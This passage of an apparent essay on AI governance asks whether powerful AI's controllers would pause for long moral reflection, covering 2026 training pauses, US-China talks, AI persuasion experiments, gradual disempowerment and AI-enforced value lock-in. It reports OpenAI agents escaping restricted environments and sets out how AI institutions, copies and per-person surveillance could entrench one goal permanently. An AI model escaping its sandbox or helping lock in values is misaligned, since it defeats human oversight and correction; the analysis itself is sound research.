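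We can roughly estimate how much the waiting period would delay Anthropic. Earlier in November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that AI help makes Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. If the company lost all of that help during the wait, it would work at about half speed. A 14-day wait would then set it back about a week, and Amodei's preferred range would set it back between a month and six weeks. The delays would be shorter if older models could go on helping. So Anthropic had adopted a short wait that would slow it only a little, and left the longer one for a time when its competitors might have to follow the same rule.

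Amodei wants Congress to write such rules into law because he thinks not everyone will adopt voluntary measures. Critics question how much restraint his company shows. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei's claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, and replies that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

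### Why safety pauses are weak evidence about waiting

All the training pauses of 2026 were for engineering work that could be completed. OpenAI stopped training because its agents were escaping from their restricted environments, and it resumed after repairing them. Anthropic wanted stronger security and better alignment by January, and said it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied. Neither company paused to decide what a very powerful AI should be used for. A pause over values would have no similar test for when to end it, so it would be harder to defend to investors after the first few months.

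The motives differ too. A company has a selfish reason to stop and fix a model that attacks other companies or ignores its instructions, but that reason disappears once the AI is obedient. These pauses therefore show that companies will wait until AI does what they want. The holding pattern has to continue after that, when the companies have a working product and a rival close behind.

These pauses still show that large companies can stop their most valuable work at short notice, and OpenAI survived doing so repeatedly. An organisation that had never paused might not know how. But the evidence covers only pauses lasting from 11 days to a few months.

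OpenAI came closest to a longer commitment. A few hours after Amodei's November essay appeared, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Such limits could in principle give people time to think while they lasted. By early December they were still only a proposal, and the word "flexible" leaves open who could raise them and when.

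Amodei rejects an open-ended halt. He considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) sets out the opposite view of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its members think many years of slowdown are needed to make the risk very small. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so they would pause research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal.

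Yet even they would have the United States resume development, as slowly as it could without losing, if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race to superintelligence regardless. Their restraint, much like that in Anthropic's February policy, depends on the rival's actions, but they would pause before knowing what the rival would do. Both sides' positions therefore depend heavily on the American and Chinese governments.

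### Washington and Beijing

President Trump has refused to slow down on AI. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he conceded that AI had some bad elements and needed careful handling, but opposed any global regulation that might control or restrain it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. When the two presidents met there, Xi instead asked for their countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported.

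The two governments are nevertheless talking. They agreed in September to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news outlet Sputnik, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced in November that a wider dialogue had begun. He expected it to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release.

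An incident channel could help with false alarms. If one of Bob's AI agents accidentally broke into a hospital network in Alice's country, he could tell her it was an accident before she treated it as an attack, though she would still have to decide whether to believe him. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest September agreement may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

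Both countries are still competing hard. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in other countries. TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI* reports that Trump then said he would ban American companies from building data centres abroad, though he admitted he had not yet discussed this with his advisers. Such steps are meant to keep the American lead, but they also give China more reason to fear the consequences of falling further behind.

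Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to Bessent in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This was the meeting's most specific result, and it could prevent a war that machines started by mistake. It would not prevent a deliberate first strike, because a president who ordered one would be the human involved. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with the competition for AI supremacy.

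The US-China relationship also depends heavily on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi that the countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. But neither man can bind his successors, and even a twenty-year period of reflection would probably have to continue under several of them.

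## Would controllers wait if they had no rival?

Rivalry explains much of the hurry in Washington, Beijing and the AI companies. To see what hurry would remain without it, suppose Alice controls the only powerful AI, it does what she wants, and nobody can attack her or catch up. She could take fifty years to work out what the future should contain. Whether she would depends on how much she minds the delay and whether she wants to know the answer.

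### What a year of delay costs

In a discussion about settling space, Christiano once guessed that society loses about a billionth of the future's value with each year of delay. That order of magnitude seems reasonable because galaxies last for billions of years. Fifty years of reflection would then lose about one part in 20 million. Someone who gives every part of the future equal weight should accept that loss for almost any improvement in the result.

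Most people care less about benefits the further off they are. Suppose Alice discounts future benefits at 3% a year, the medium rate in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026). An outcome 50 years away is then worth 1/1.03^50, or about 23%, of what it would be worth to her today. She would therefore prefer to spend 50 years on reflection only if it made the outcome more than four times as good.

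| Length of the wait | Cost if the whole future counts equally | How many times better the outcome must be at a 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 part in a billion | 1.03 |
| 10 years | 1 part in 100 million | 1.3 |
| 50 years | 1 part in 20 million | 4.4 |
| 100 years | 1 part in 10 million | 19 |
| 1,000 years | 1 part in a million | about 7 trillion |

We can use the same numbers to work out how sure Alice would have to be of her plan to act at once. Suppose the plan is either exactly right or worthless, and reflection would always find the right one. If she weighs the whole future equally, she should wait 50 years unless the chance that she is wrong is below one in 20 million. At a 3% discount rate, she should wait 50 years only if that chance is above 77%. At the same rate, though, she should wait a month if the chance is above about one in 400, so even an impatient controller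 would give up very little by waiting if fast AI systems could finish the reflection in weeks.

If Alice is patient, she loses so little by waiting that she should worry much more about what might go wrong in the meantime. A 0.1% yearly risk of losing the whole future is a million times larger than the loss Christiano attributes to a year's delay. Even a patient Alice would have a reason to stop waiting if her own government were becoming unstable.

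The 3% calculation also assumes that acting now would benefit Alice now, but much of what she could commit permanently would not. A ship bound for another large galaxy would take millions of years to arrive, and discounted at 3% a year, whatever it does there is worth practically nothing to her today. That gives her no reason to hurry or to be careful. Her impatience seems more likely to make her careless about the distant future than hasty, since she might sign the galaxy away in return for something she can enjoy this year.

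### Death and suffering

About 170,000 people die every day. At that rate, more than three billion would die during a fifty-year wait, possibly including Alice and everyone she loves.

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He considers only the interests of people who already exist. If they have 40 years left on average, and superintelligent medicine would give them 1,400, then launching it immediately raises their life expectancy even if it has a 97% chance of killing everyone. His more detailed models, which allow for safety research, often favour getting to AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. *a simple model of agi deployment risk* concludes that selfish people who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity.

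Some people would hurry for the sake of others. *why i reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* opposes the view that preventing extinction matters far more than speeding up technology that could save billions of lives. It traces that view to an earlier essay by Bostrom.

But these arguments are about when to launch advanced AI, and Alice already has an obedient one. She can tell it to cure diseases while she leaves the long-term future open. The cures would also make it easier for her to wait. If her yearly risk of death is constant, her chance of surviving a fifty-year reflection is about 29% with a life expectancy of 40 years and about 96% with a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Bostrom likewise finds that lower death rates lengthen the best delay before launch. If medicine were about to cut age-related decline by 90%, a 50-year delay would carry no more risk of death than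 a delay of under ten years does now.

Waiting is harder before the cures arrive, especially if Alice is old. Bostrom cites a survey of hospital patients aged 80 and over, where more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The people who made decisions for them underestimated this reluctance. Old age doesn't seem to make people care less about the time they have left, so an elderly controller might well approve a drastic technology before anyone understood its wider effects.

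Someone who doesn't fear death may still think it cruel to wait while others suffer. MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse point out in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that people slaughter some 200 million chickens a day. If Alice thinks this is a catastrophe, she can ban factory farming before the philosophers finish deliberating and leave her successors free to lift the ban if they learn that she was mistaken. But if she expects them to lift it for bad reasons and makes it permanent, they won't be able to correct her mistake.

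### Taking the benefits first

Alice can have benefits such as medicine without deciding what the universe is for. She could use up everything that orbits the Sun, and make everybody on Earth extremely rich, while leaving almost all the resources of the wider universe uncommitted. The Sun is one of more than 100 billion stars in our galaxy alone.

Most people may be content without the best possible life. Arel (2025), in *Viatopia and Buy-In*, calls them "satisficers", meaning that they are satisfied once their main needs and desires are met. Arel expects advanced AI to provide far more than that while safeguards block the most dangerous paths, which would give humanity time to come round to reflection gradually.

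Controllers may be less easily satisfied than most people. Someone who runs a great power or a leading AI company has often kept striving long after becoming comfortable. Contentment also prevents rash action more than it encourages reflection. Arel distinguishes between persuading people to reflect before they make large, irreversible changes and getting them to act on the conclusions. A contented public might accept a long wait, never reflect during it, and ignore the conclusions if someone else did the reflecting.

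A more hopeful argument is that great wealth will make people generous. Once people can buy everything they want for themselves, they might spend nearly all their remaining money on others, even if they care about them only a little. MacAskill and Moorhouse take this argument seriously but find little sign of such generosity among today's billionaires. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would produce $800 billion a year at an assumed real return of 5%. They give away around $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that income. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that this is weak evidence, and a yearly figure doesn't show how much billionaires will eventually give away. But it does suggest that wealth alone doesn't make people generous.

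Some selfish desires also have no natural limit. A person might want to own galaxies as collector's items, or to see more and more shrines to herself. If she doesn't discount the future, she loses as little by waiting as a patient altruist does, because a year's delay reduces her shrines by perhaps a billionth. Fifty years of moral reflection would lose her very little, but she may see no point in it.

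### Who would want the answer?

Philosophers distinguish two ways of being motivated to do good. Alice might want to help the poor simply because she cares about them. Or she might want to do whatever is best, and help the poor because she currently believes that is best. Philosophers call this second kind of motivation being motivated by the good *de dicto*. If Alice learns that something else would be better, she will change her plans only if she has the second kind.

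A holding pattern needs controllers who would change their plans. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that many people would, even with superintelligent advice:

- Some will accept reflection only within limits. They may want to know what environmentalism or their religion requires, but not whether it is true. Politicians today mostly choose advisers who already share their outlook.
- Others won't want to act on ethical reflection at all. Suppose you suspect that after countless years of thought you would see no reason to favour your partner over a stranger. You would probably still buy your partner a birthday present.
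- Self-interested people will ask their advisers how to get more of what they want. Even if every adviser agreed about what was good, that would not move them.

They suspect that most people today would be confused by the idea of reflecting on the good, expect such reflection to leave their views unchanged, or find their idealised selves unpleasantly alien. This is their impression, not a survey result, but it fits how people usually behave, since few of us act as if we were profoundly ignorant about morality and eager to learn more.

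The AI could explain its conclusions to Alice, which would help if she had made a factual mistake or an obvious error in reasoning. But an argument that would persuade her after a million years of thought may not persuade her today. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the task to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. If Alice has already decided to trust what her wiser self would think, she might accept the conclusion anyway. Otherwise she will probably keep her present view.

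Someone who is certain of her values has even less reason to wait, and obedient AI would let her act on that certainty. Dai thinks people will probably lose more than half of the future's potential value by deliberating badly, for instance by falling for bad ideas and telling their AI to lock them in. Christiano guesses that they will lose about 10% to mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% to harder ones. He thinks the main danger in the first group is that people will become able to lock in a poor view, so he is inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment even when people want to make them. Neither has data for these figures, and they disagree largely about whether people eventually recover from bad ideas. But even the lower guess is far more than delay would lose, and the danger exists whether or not the controllers have a rival.

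Controllers may also decide not to wait because they fear that reflection would change their values. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 30% chance that reflection will give her new values, and that the resulting future would be worth half as much by her present standards. Reflection then has an expected loss of 15% by those standards. Faster AI and longer lives would not reduce this loss, because it is the same whether reflection takes a week or a century. But if Alice wants whatever is best, she will usually see the same change as correcting an error and count it as a gain. Two controllers with the same discount rate and forecasts could therefore make opposite choices about whether to wait.

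### Would reflection bring people together?

If several friendly controllers agreed to reflect, they might hope their views would converge, which would make waiting much easier to justify. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this would produce a nearly ideal future only if most people with power reached the right view and were motivated to act on it. They argue that this is unlikely, whether or not there are moral truths.

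If there are moral truths, the correct view may strike most people as very strange and demand more than they want to give. They could come to believe it without caring enough to act. Or, if moral belief always motivates, they might avoid learning the truth because it would make them act against their own interests. Many people already dislike being lectured about how much they should give to charity.

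If there are no such truths, nothing in the world leads people who start from different intuitions to agree. Even two utilitarians who both want as much happiness as possible could disagree about which experiences are happiest, or about what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. Either disagreement could make one person's ideal future nearly worthless to the other.

Today's agreement on health, wealth and freedom offers little reassurance that people's values will converge, because these goods are useful for almost any purpose. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and small differences in their values may lead to large disagreements as they do more. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* likewise finds no adequate reason to assume that a surviving society will very probably converge on something close to the best.

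Controllers might stop deliberating early because they expect to disagree later. If they mostly agree now but expect reflection to drive them apart, some will want to lock in today's rough consensus. They would give up a chance of finding a better answer to avoid living with one that another controller prefers.

A good future may not require many people to aim at the good. In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano (2013) described two routes to a good future. People who want good lives for themselves might bargain to create a world that is good to live in, or people with altruistic values might use their influence to create one. He expected the future to be much more altruistic than the present. *Should we expect the future to be good* replies that even if altruists gain disproportionate influence, it is unclear whether they will use it successfully.

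Hardly anyone in history worked to enrich humanity as a whole, but self-interested trade and cooperation did so anyway. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this would continue, and that a world of selfish people with superintelligent help could be vastly better than today's. But it would probably still be only a fraction as good as it could be. Selfish people won't create happy lives that bring them no benefit, and they may create miserable digital servants that are useful to them. If nature or beauty matters apart from anyone's enjoyment of it, they would also have too little reason to protect it.

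MacAskill now puts the expected value of the future, assuming humanity survives, at 5–10% of what it could be, up from his earlier estimate of less than 1%. Much of his hope rests on bargains between people with different values, which could work even if only a minority cared about the good.

### Power and succession

Alice may be willing to wait even if she loves power, because an undecided future keeps everybody dependent on her. With no rival, she can enjoy that for as long as she lives. She might be content to postpone every ethical question except who gets to decide the answers. Her difficulty comes when the reflection ends, because its conclusions might require her to share or give up her power.

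Fear of losing office does give controllers a reason to hurry. If Alice has a 3% chance of being replaced each year, she has only about a 22% chance of still being in charge after 50 years. If she regards anything her successor would do as worthless, this risk has nearly the same effect as a 3% discount rate. If she also discounts the future at 3% a year, an outcome 50 years away is worth about 5% as much to her as the same outcome now, so reflection would have to make it about 20 times better to justify the wait.

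How much this matters depends on what Alice thinks of her successors. If she expects them to continue the reflection honestly, she loses some status by leaving office but very little of the future she wants. If she expects a fanatic to replace her, she has a reason to act early, even if she is impartial and very patient. She might try to remove the danger by making her rule permanent, but that would settle who decides for everyone before the reflection was done.

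## Can competition change values while people still deliberate?

Reflection can also go wrong without an attack or a decision to end it. Alice and Bob might think peacefully for decades while the contest between them slowly changes what they believe and want. They would then carry out conclusions shaped more by the contest than by their own judgement. Decoupling was supposed to prevent this by leaving the competition to AI, but some kinds of competition still affect the people deliberating.

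### Talking as a way to compete

Alice needs to talk to Bob to deliberate well. They have conflicting wishes to settle, he knows things she doesn't, and she can judge a view better after hearing it from someone who takes it seriously. But every conversation gives Bob a chance to leave out awkward facts, mislead her or play on her fears.

If the cleverer of Alice and Bob can manipulate the other, each has a reason to become cleverer faster. Alice may have wanted to change her own mind slowly, and to hand decisions to AI only once she trusted its judgement, but now she has to hurry in case Bob becomes able to manipulate her first. This is a security dilemma in which the threat is manipulation through argument, and Christiano has no clean solution to it.

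He suggests they could split up and think separately, perhaps for a very long time, but then they would learn nothing from each other, and either might turn hostile without the other knowing. Alternatively, they could agree not to race ahead or manipulate each other, but somebody would first have to work out what counts as manipulation. Dai complained that almost nobody was studying that question.

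Mistrust can do damage even if nobody is manipulating anyone. One commenter on Christiano's proposal pointed out that small groups whose members trust each other could still deliberate, but outsiders would have no reason to believe what those groups reported. A group might solve an important problem in ethics and be unable to convince anyone else.

Competition also affects what people can agree on. Before Alice and Bob know who will win, both would gladly promise to treat the loser with respect. But their AI systems compete much faster than people can negotiate. By the time Alice and Bob have worked out the terms, one of them may be far stronger and no longer interested.

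### How persuasive is AI already?

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) that AI can already out-argue very good human persuaders in writing. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated it again. A typical chat lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

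The human side included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also invited the best performers from a tournament they held for 1,154 members of the public, and hired professional canvassers from a fundraising firm.

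| Who did the persuading | Shift towards the proposal, in points, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

For the coaching, 43 debaters came back to practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They did slightly better afterwards, but the improvement could have been due to chance.

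The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims. People were also hardly more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of the partner's claims were false. So someone who wins these exchanges may simply have made more claims, which weakens the hope that open discussion will lead to the truth.

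The same result suggests a fairly easy defence. Alice could tell her AI to pass on Bob's messages only if they are short and arrive at human speed. On these figures, the messages would then be roughly as persuasive as those of a very well-prepared champion debater. Later systems may be more persuasive in 50 words, though, and the rule would also slow down honest arguments.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, while those who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more.

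When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. The effect on donations had also disappeared. Because the participants were paid volunteers discussing public policy with strangers, the experiments provide little evidence about whether AI could change someone's deepest values.

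But a controller might talk to AI every day for decades. If each conversation permanently shifted her opinion by 1.9 points, ten would shift it by 19. Nobody has tested whether the effects add up like this, and a rival AI arguing the other way might cancel them. Hackenburg and colleagues note that if both sides rent their AI from the same supplier, the supplier could favor one side by choosing which positions its systems will argue for. Making the AI obedient would not prevent this, because it would obey its controller and not the people it talks to.

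### Does good thinking depend on competition?

Dai suspects that Alice would be making a mistake if she shielded her thinking from competition as completely as she could, because people may have learned to deliberate well only under competitive pressure. Today's standards of evidence and argument came largely from the European Enlightenment. In his view, they spread mostly by conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid being conquered or to catch up in living standards. He thinks that without the right kind of pressure, a society's standards can quickly slip or drift at random, and that nobody knows how to prevent this.

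Christiano partly agrees, so he would like to keep some competitive pressure. He worries, for example, about careless people who would build a dangerous AI or drive themselves mad if they had long enough to think. Competition would normally take resources away from them first.

He thought he and Dai differed mainly over how common such failures would be. On the optimistic view, a few people go wrong and competition eliminates them. On the pessimistic view, nearly everyone goes wrong, and competition is the only reason there has been any progress. On an even more pessimistic view, everyone goes wrong eventually, so humanity has to keep splitting into groups and letting the better ones win.

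Christiano saw little evidence that societies often slip back permanently. He also found little support for the idea that comfort might make recovery harder. On that view, Communist China may have changed course only because it had failed to meet basic material needs, and a society with secure property and plenty for everyone would never have that reason to change. But violence and insecure property seem to have been essential to many of the worst episodes, and decoupling is supposed to remove both.

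Dai replied that nobody could have direct evidence of permanent decline without seeing the far future, but that he could see severe decline already. In policy debates where he lived, people had begun to weigh arguments by the speaker's race and sex. On the other side of politics, several people close to him had become certain that someone had stolen an American presidential election by hacking voting machines, and he couldn't talk them out of it. One of them, whom he had trusted with much of his money, feared for Dai's life because Dai was going to get a COVID vaccine.

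Dai also offered two explanations of how standards might drift. The first is that people hold beliefs partly for show, as they wear clothes, so standards of argument can change like fashions. Some groups happened to find standards that worked unusually well and spread them by outcompeting others. Without competition, nothing obvious would correct the next change for the worse. The second is that new technology can change how people argue without anyone intending it, as cable news and social media did. People could isolate their deliberation from new technology, but he wasn't sure how many would, or whether they would ever recover from the damage already done.

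This disagreement underlies their different guesses about how much of the future's value bad deliberation would lose. Dai guesses more than half, and Christiano about 20%. Christiano thinks competition might halve the 10% he expects people to lose through easily avoidable mistakes, but would do little to reduce the rest of the loss. On his figures, competitive discipline would save about 5% of the future's value, which is a good reason to keep some of it but a weak reason to give up on decoupling.

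Most of the gap between Dai and Christiano could come from different views about recovery. Suppose a community has a 10% chance in each generation of falling for a disastrous idea, and a 90% chance of recovering in each generation after that. In the long run, about 10% of communities will be in a bad state at any time. If the chance of recovery is only 10%, the share rises to half, and if it is 2%, to about 83%. These rates are invented, but they show that Dai and Christiano could agree about how often people go wrong and still reach very different totals. Dai asked Christiano what would make almost everyone eventually "snap out of" their bad ideas.

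History doesn't easily settle the question, because nearly every society we know about had rivals. When societies recovered from their mistakes, people might have corrected them on their own, or competition might have forced them to. A few hundred years of secure, prosperous life without rivals would be good evidence, but a holding pattern is the experiment that would produce it.

Even Christiano, the more optimistic of the two, considers bad deliberation about as important a problem as AI alignment. He guesses that people invest 10 to 100 times less in solving it.

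Competition may have shaped people's values as well as their standards of argument. *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* argues that human values aren't arbitrary and evolved through the same harsh competition that produced complex life. If so, Alice can't treat everything competition does to her values as corruption, since competition gave her those values. But competition produced kindness among people who needed each other, and it may not do so again among machines that don't need people. AI systems might cooperate with each other and leave humans out.

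Competition also gives people a reason to argue. Much of what they say is meant to show that they are clever, loyal or successful, because this wins them allies, partners and jobs. If AI does all the competing, people might become somewhat less vain and tribal, but they might also put much less energy into public debate.

Alice could try to get some of the benefit of competition without the danger. Christiano suggests that a careful deliberator would look for choices that would make her lose a real contest, then ask herself whether she still endorses them. This only works for people careful enough to do it, and he suspects most of us aren't.

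### Can Alice's successors keep her values?

Suppose Alice thinks well and nobody manipulates her. Competition might still favour some values over others. There is a three-step argument about whether this will continue once AI does the competing:

1. Some values help people win. Those who love work tend to end up richer than those who love leisure, so over time they have more influence.
2. A shrewd lover of leisure will notice this, work hard now and enjoy the leisure later. If everyone is this shrewd, values no longer affect who wins. The strategy-stealing assumption relies on the same reasoning.
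3. But she has to make sure that whoever spends the winnings still shares her values, whether that is her future self, her children or a new version of her AI. Someone who is happy with any powerful successor can skip the checks and move faster.

People already make this trade-off. Some give to charity while young because they fear losing the desire to later. Some religious people avoid learning things that might shake their faith. A country that founds colonies may lose control of them but still shape the world through them, while a more cautious country stays at home.

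One proponent of this argument thinks there is a more than 30% chance that competition will keep shaping values indefinitely. Such competition should favour people who take moderate care over the most reckless, because someone who took no care at all would leave few successors like herself.

A moderate amount of checking may not be enough for Alice. Suppose each new version of her AI has a 99.9% chance of keeping her instructions intact, and nobody can repair a failure. After 1,000 versions, there is only about a 37% chance that the AI still follows them. At 99.99% per version, the chance is about 90%. But if the additional checking slows her growth by even a small percentage, she falls far behind her competitors over a very long wait.

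Critics think that checking a successor AI will soon take negligible effort. An AI about to build its own successor has every reason to check it thoroughly, since a hostile one would be a disaster, and it will have vast computing power to do so. It would also have to work out the theory only once, so later upgrades would take almost no extra work. The proponent replies that the problem gets harder as the minds involved become more capable. A superintelligence could surely align a mind as simple as ours in five minutes, but aligning another superintelligence might take new ideas every time.

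If engineers have made AI obedient and can keep it obedient through every upgrade with little effort, the critics are right about AI, but the argument still applies to people. Alice can't test her future self the way she tests her software, and over a long reflection she will have to pass her power to somebody else. A rival who doesn't mind what his heirs become can let them experiment freely with technology that alters their minds.

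It's hard to say how much the deliberators would lose. Carlsmith worries about "locust-like" values, whose holders care only about growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. A commenter on his talk thinks there is perhaps an 80% chance that defenders will have the advantage in space, and estimates that about 20% of the future's value would be lost if nobody restrained the locusts. Continued competition would also make it harder for a fanatic to lock in everyone's values forever. But the proponent of the three-step argument guesses that a future run by AI systems with values of their own would be about a tenth as good as one that humans controlled.

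### What if every AI obeys?

Competition can also weaken the influence of whole populations without anyone planning it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people. AI could remove that dependence, and society could then drift away from what people want even if every AI did the job it was given.

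For more than a century, about 60% of national income in the United States has gone to workers. If machines do the work, that money goes to whoever owns them, whether or not the machines are obedient. The owners could still hold a long reflection, but most other people would have lost the income and bargaining power that gave others a reason to listen to them.

Governments also depend on citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. States that get most of their revenue from oil tend to answer less to their citizens, and a state that got most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies might do the same. Obedience makes the problem worse, because a perfectly obedient AI would fire on a crowd if its controller wanted it to, while human soldiers sometimes refuse.

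The effect on culture is the most direct threat to deliberation. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a very harmful ideology used to be limited by its need for human followers, because a community it ruined would eventually lose out to others. Dai fears losing much the same check. AI can write, refine and spread ideas without a community of human followers. Each system may be doing what a customer asked, such as making the most gripping series or the most effective campaign, even though no customer wanted the combined result.

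The change could also happen faster than people can adapt. People took decades to become wary of spam, online radicalisation and social media addiction. AI could produce subtler versions of all of these at once, along with AI companions that offer more patience and affection than most human friends. Controllers live in the same culture as everyone else, so their values may shift too, and the shift may feel to them like learning.

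Other parts of the argument depend on AI systems that don't clearly answer to anyone. In the most extreme version, nearly all economic activity goes into calculations that no human understands or wants, and machines make culture for other machines. If every AI obeyed a controller, the controllers could order their systems to stop. But a company that paused to check every decision would lose business to one that didn't, so each controller might wait until all the others had given the order.

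Trying to fix one problem can make another worse. A government could replace lost wages with a generous income for everyone, but people would then rely for their living on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out opposition. The scenarios include feedback that increases the danger but none that limits it, so the society they describe slides into catastrophe without serious resistance. People respond to what they think is coming, as when depositors who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and make it fail. Workers or voters who expect to lose their influence may organise long before they lose it. Jedlička therefore expects the future to branch, and sometimes reverse, in ways that a steady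 trend can't show.

This is a fair criticism of treating the drift as inevitable, but it doesn't show that the opposition would win. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and they expect people who refuse to hand things over to AI to lose out to those who don't. AI surveillance could also help governments break up protests before they start. Resistance therefore has its best chance early, while employers still need workers and governments still need soldiers. It might also cause the major social conflict that Jedlička thinks these scenarios overlook, and people would find it hard to think calmly about what to value during such a conflict.

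## Why would acting early be hard to undo?

A hasty decision about the future would do limited damage if its effects didn't last. Most attempts at permanent rule so far have failed, and Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted only 12 years. If anything Alice imposed early would also be temporary, the fourth premise of the instability argument would be false, and people could resume deliberating after she was gone.

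Past rulers died, their heirs disagreed with them, their soldiers changed sides and their neighbours invaded. AI might remove all of these obstacles.

### How an AI-run institution could keep a goal

Suppose Alice wants a particular constitution enforced forever. *AGI and Lock-in* describes how an institution run by AI could do this.

Alice first has to record what she wants. Writing is a poor way to do it, because we can't ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about technologies invented since. She could instead store a mind that understands the constitution, such as a digital copy of a human brain or an AI that had spent a long time asking her how to apply the rules in difficult cases. This step assumes that engineers can give an AI a lasting goal. Finnveden and colleagues think this is easier than the general problem of aligning AI. A human-level system would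 be enough, it needn't share Alice's values exactly, and it can be slow and expensive if the institution is strong enough to ban faster competitors.

An obedient AI follows its controller's latest order, so Alice could cancel the constitution whenever she liked. To make the constitution permanent, she has to order her AI to build a system that will refuse to cancel it, even on her orders.

The institution then has to keep the record intact. Computers can do this by comparing several copies and using the version most of them share. If each copy has a 1% chance of an error at a given place between checks, a majority of three copies will be wrong there about once in 3,400 checks, and a majority of eleven about once in two billion. This assumes errors occur independently in each copy. A meteor could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would store them on different continents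 and eventually on other planets. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all.

Even if the data is preserved, the AI systems doing the daily work might not keep the same goal, because they have to learn about a changing world and learning might alter what they value. The institution could regularly reset them to a tested state and start up fresh copies of the original mind to judge important decisions. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill compares consulting such copies to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means. The institution could also give several copies the same facts in different orders, to see whether the order changes their verdict. These checks work only if the checkers can recognise a change in values, perhaps by reading the other systems' thoughts, and if whatever changed those systems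 doesn't change the checkers too.

If checking fails, the institution could stop its systems from learning anything dangerous, such as arguments that made them doubt the constitution, or it could prevent everyone from doing philosophy. Even an incoherent set of values might last if nobody could examine it. This would be about the worst possible outcome for people who had hoped to keep deliberating.

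Finally, the institution needs to control force. A human army can desert its ruler, but MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that permanent loyalty would be much easier to secure from AI. The institution also has to stop anyone else from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a comparable power or escaping into space. One extreme method would be to have an AI watch each person. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year for each person watched. Computing prices have historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. At the slowest of those rates, the annual cost per person would fall to about $2,400 within twenty years.

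This last step assumes that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic dominance. Finnveden and colleagues are mainly unsure about hacking, because a single flaw might do worldwide damage if power is highly centralised.

They think the arguments about storage and force are solid, but they are somewhat less certain about the argument for keeping AI systems loyal to the goal. They are most confident that such an institution could last for millions of years on Earth, because it could give up all growth and technical progress if it had to. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think a society could, more likely than not, remain stable for a trillion years.

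### Other ways to make values last

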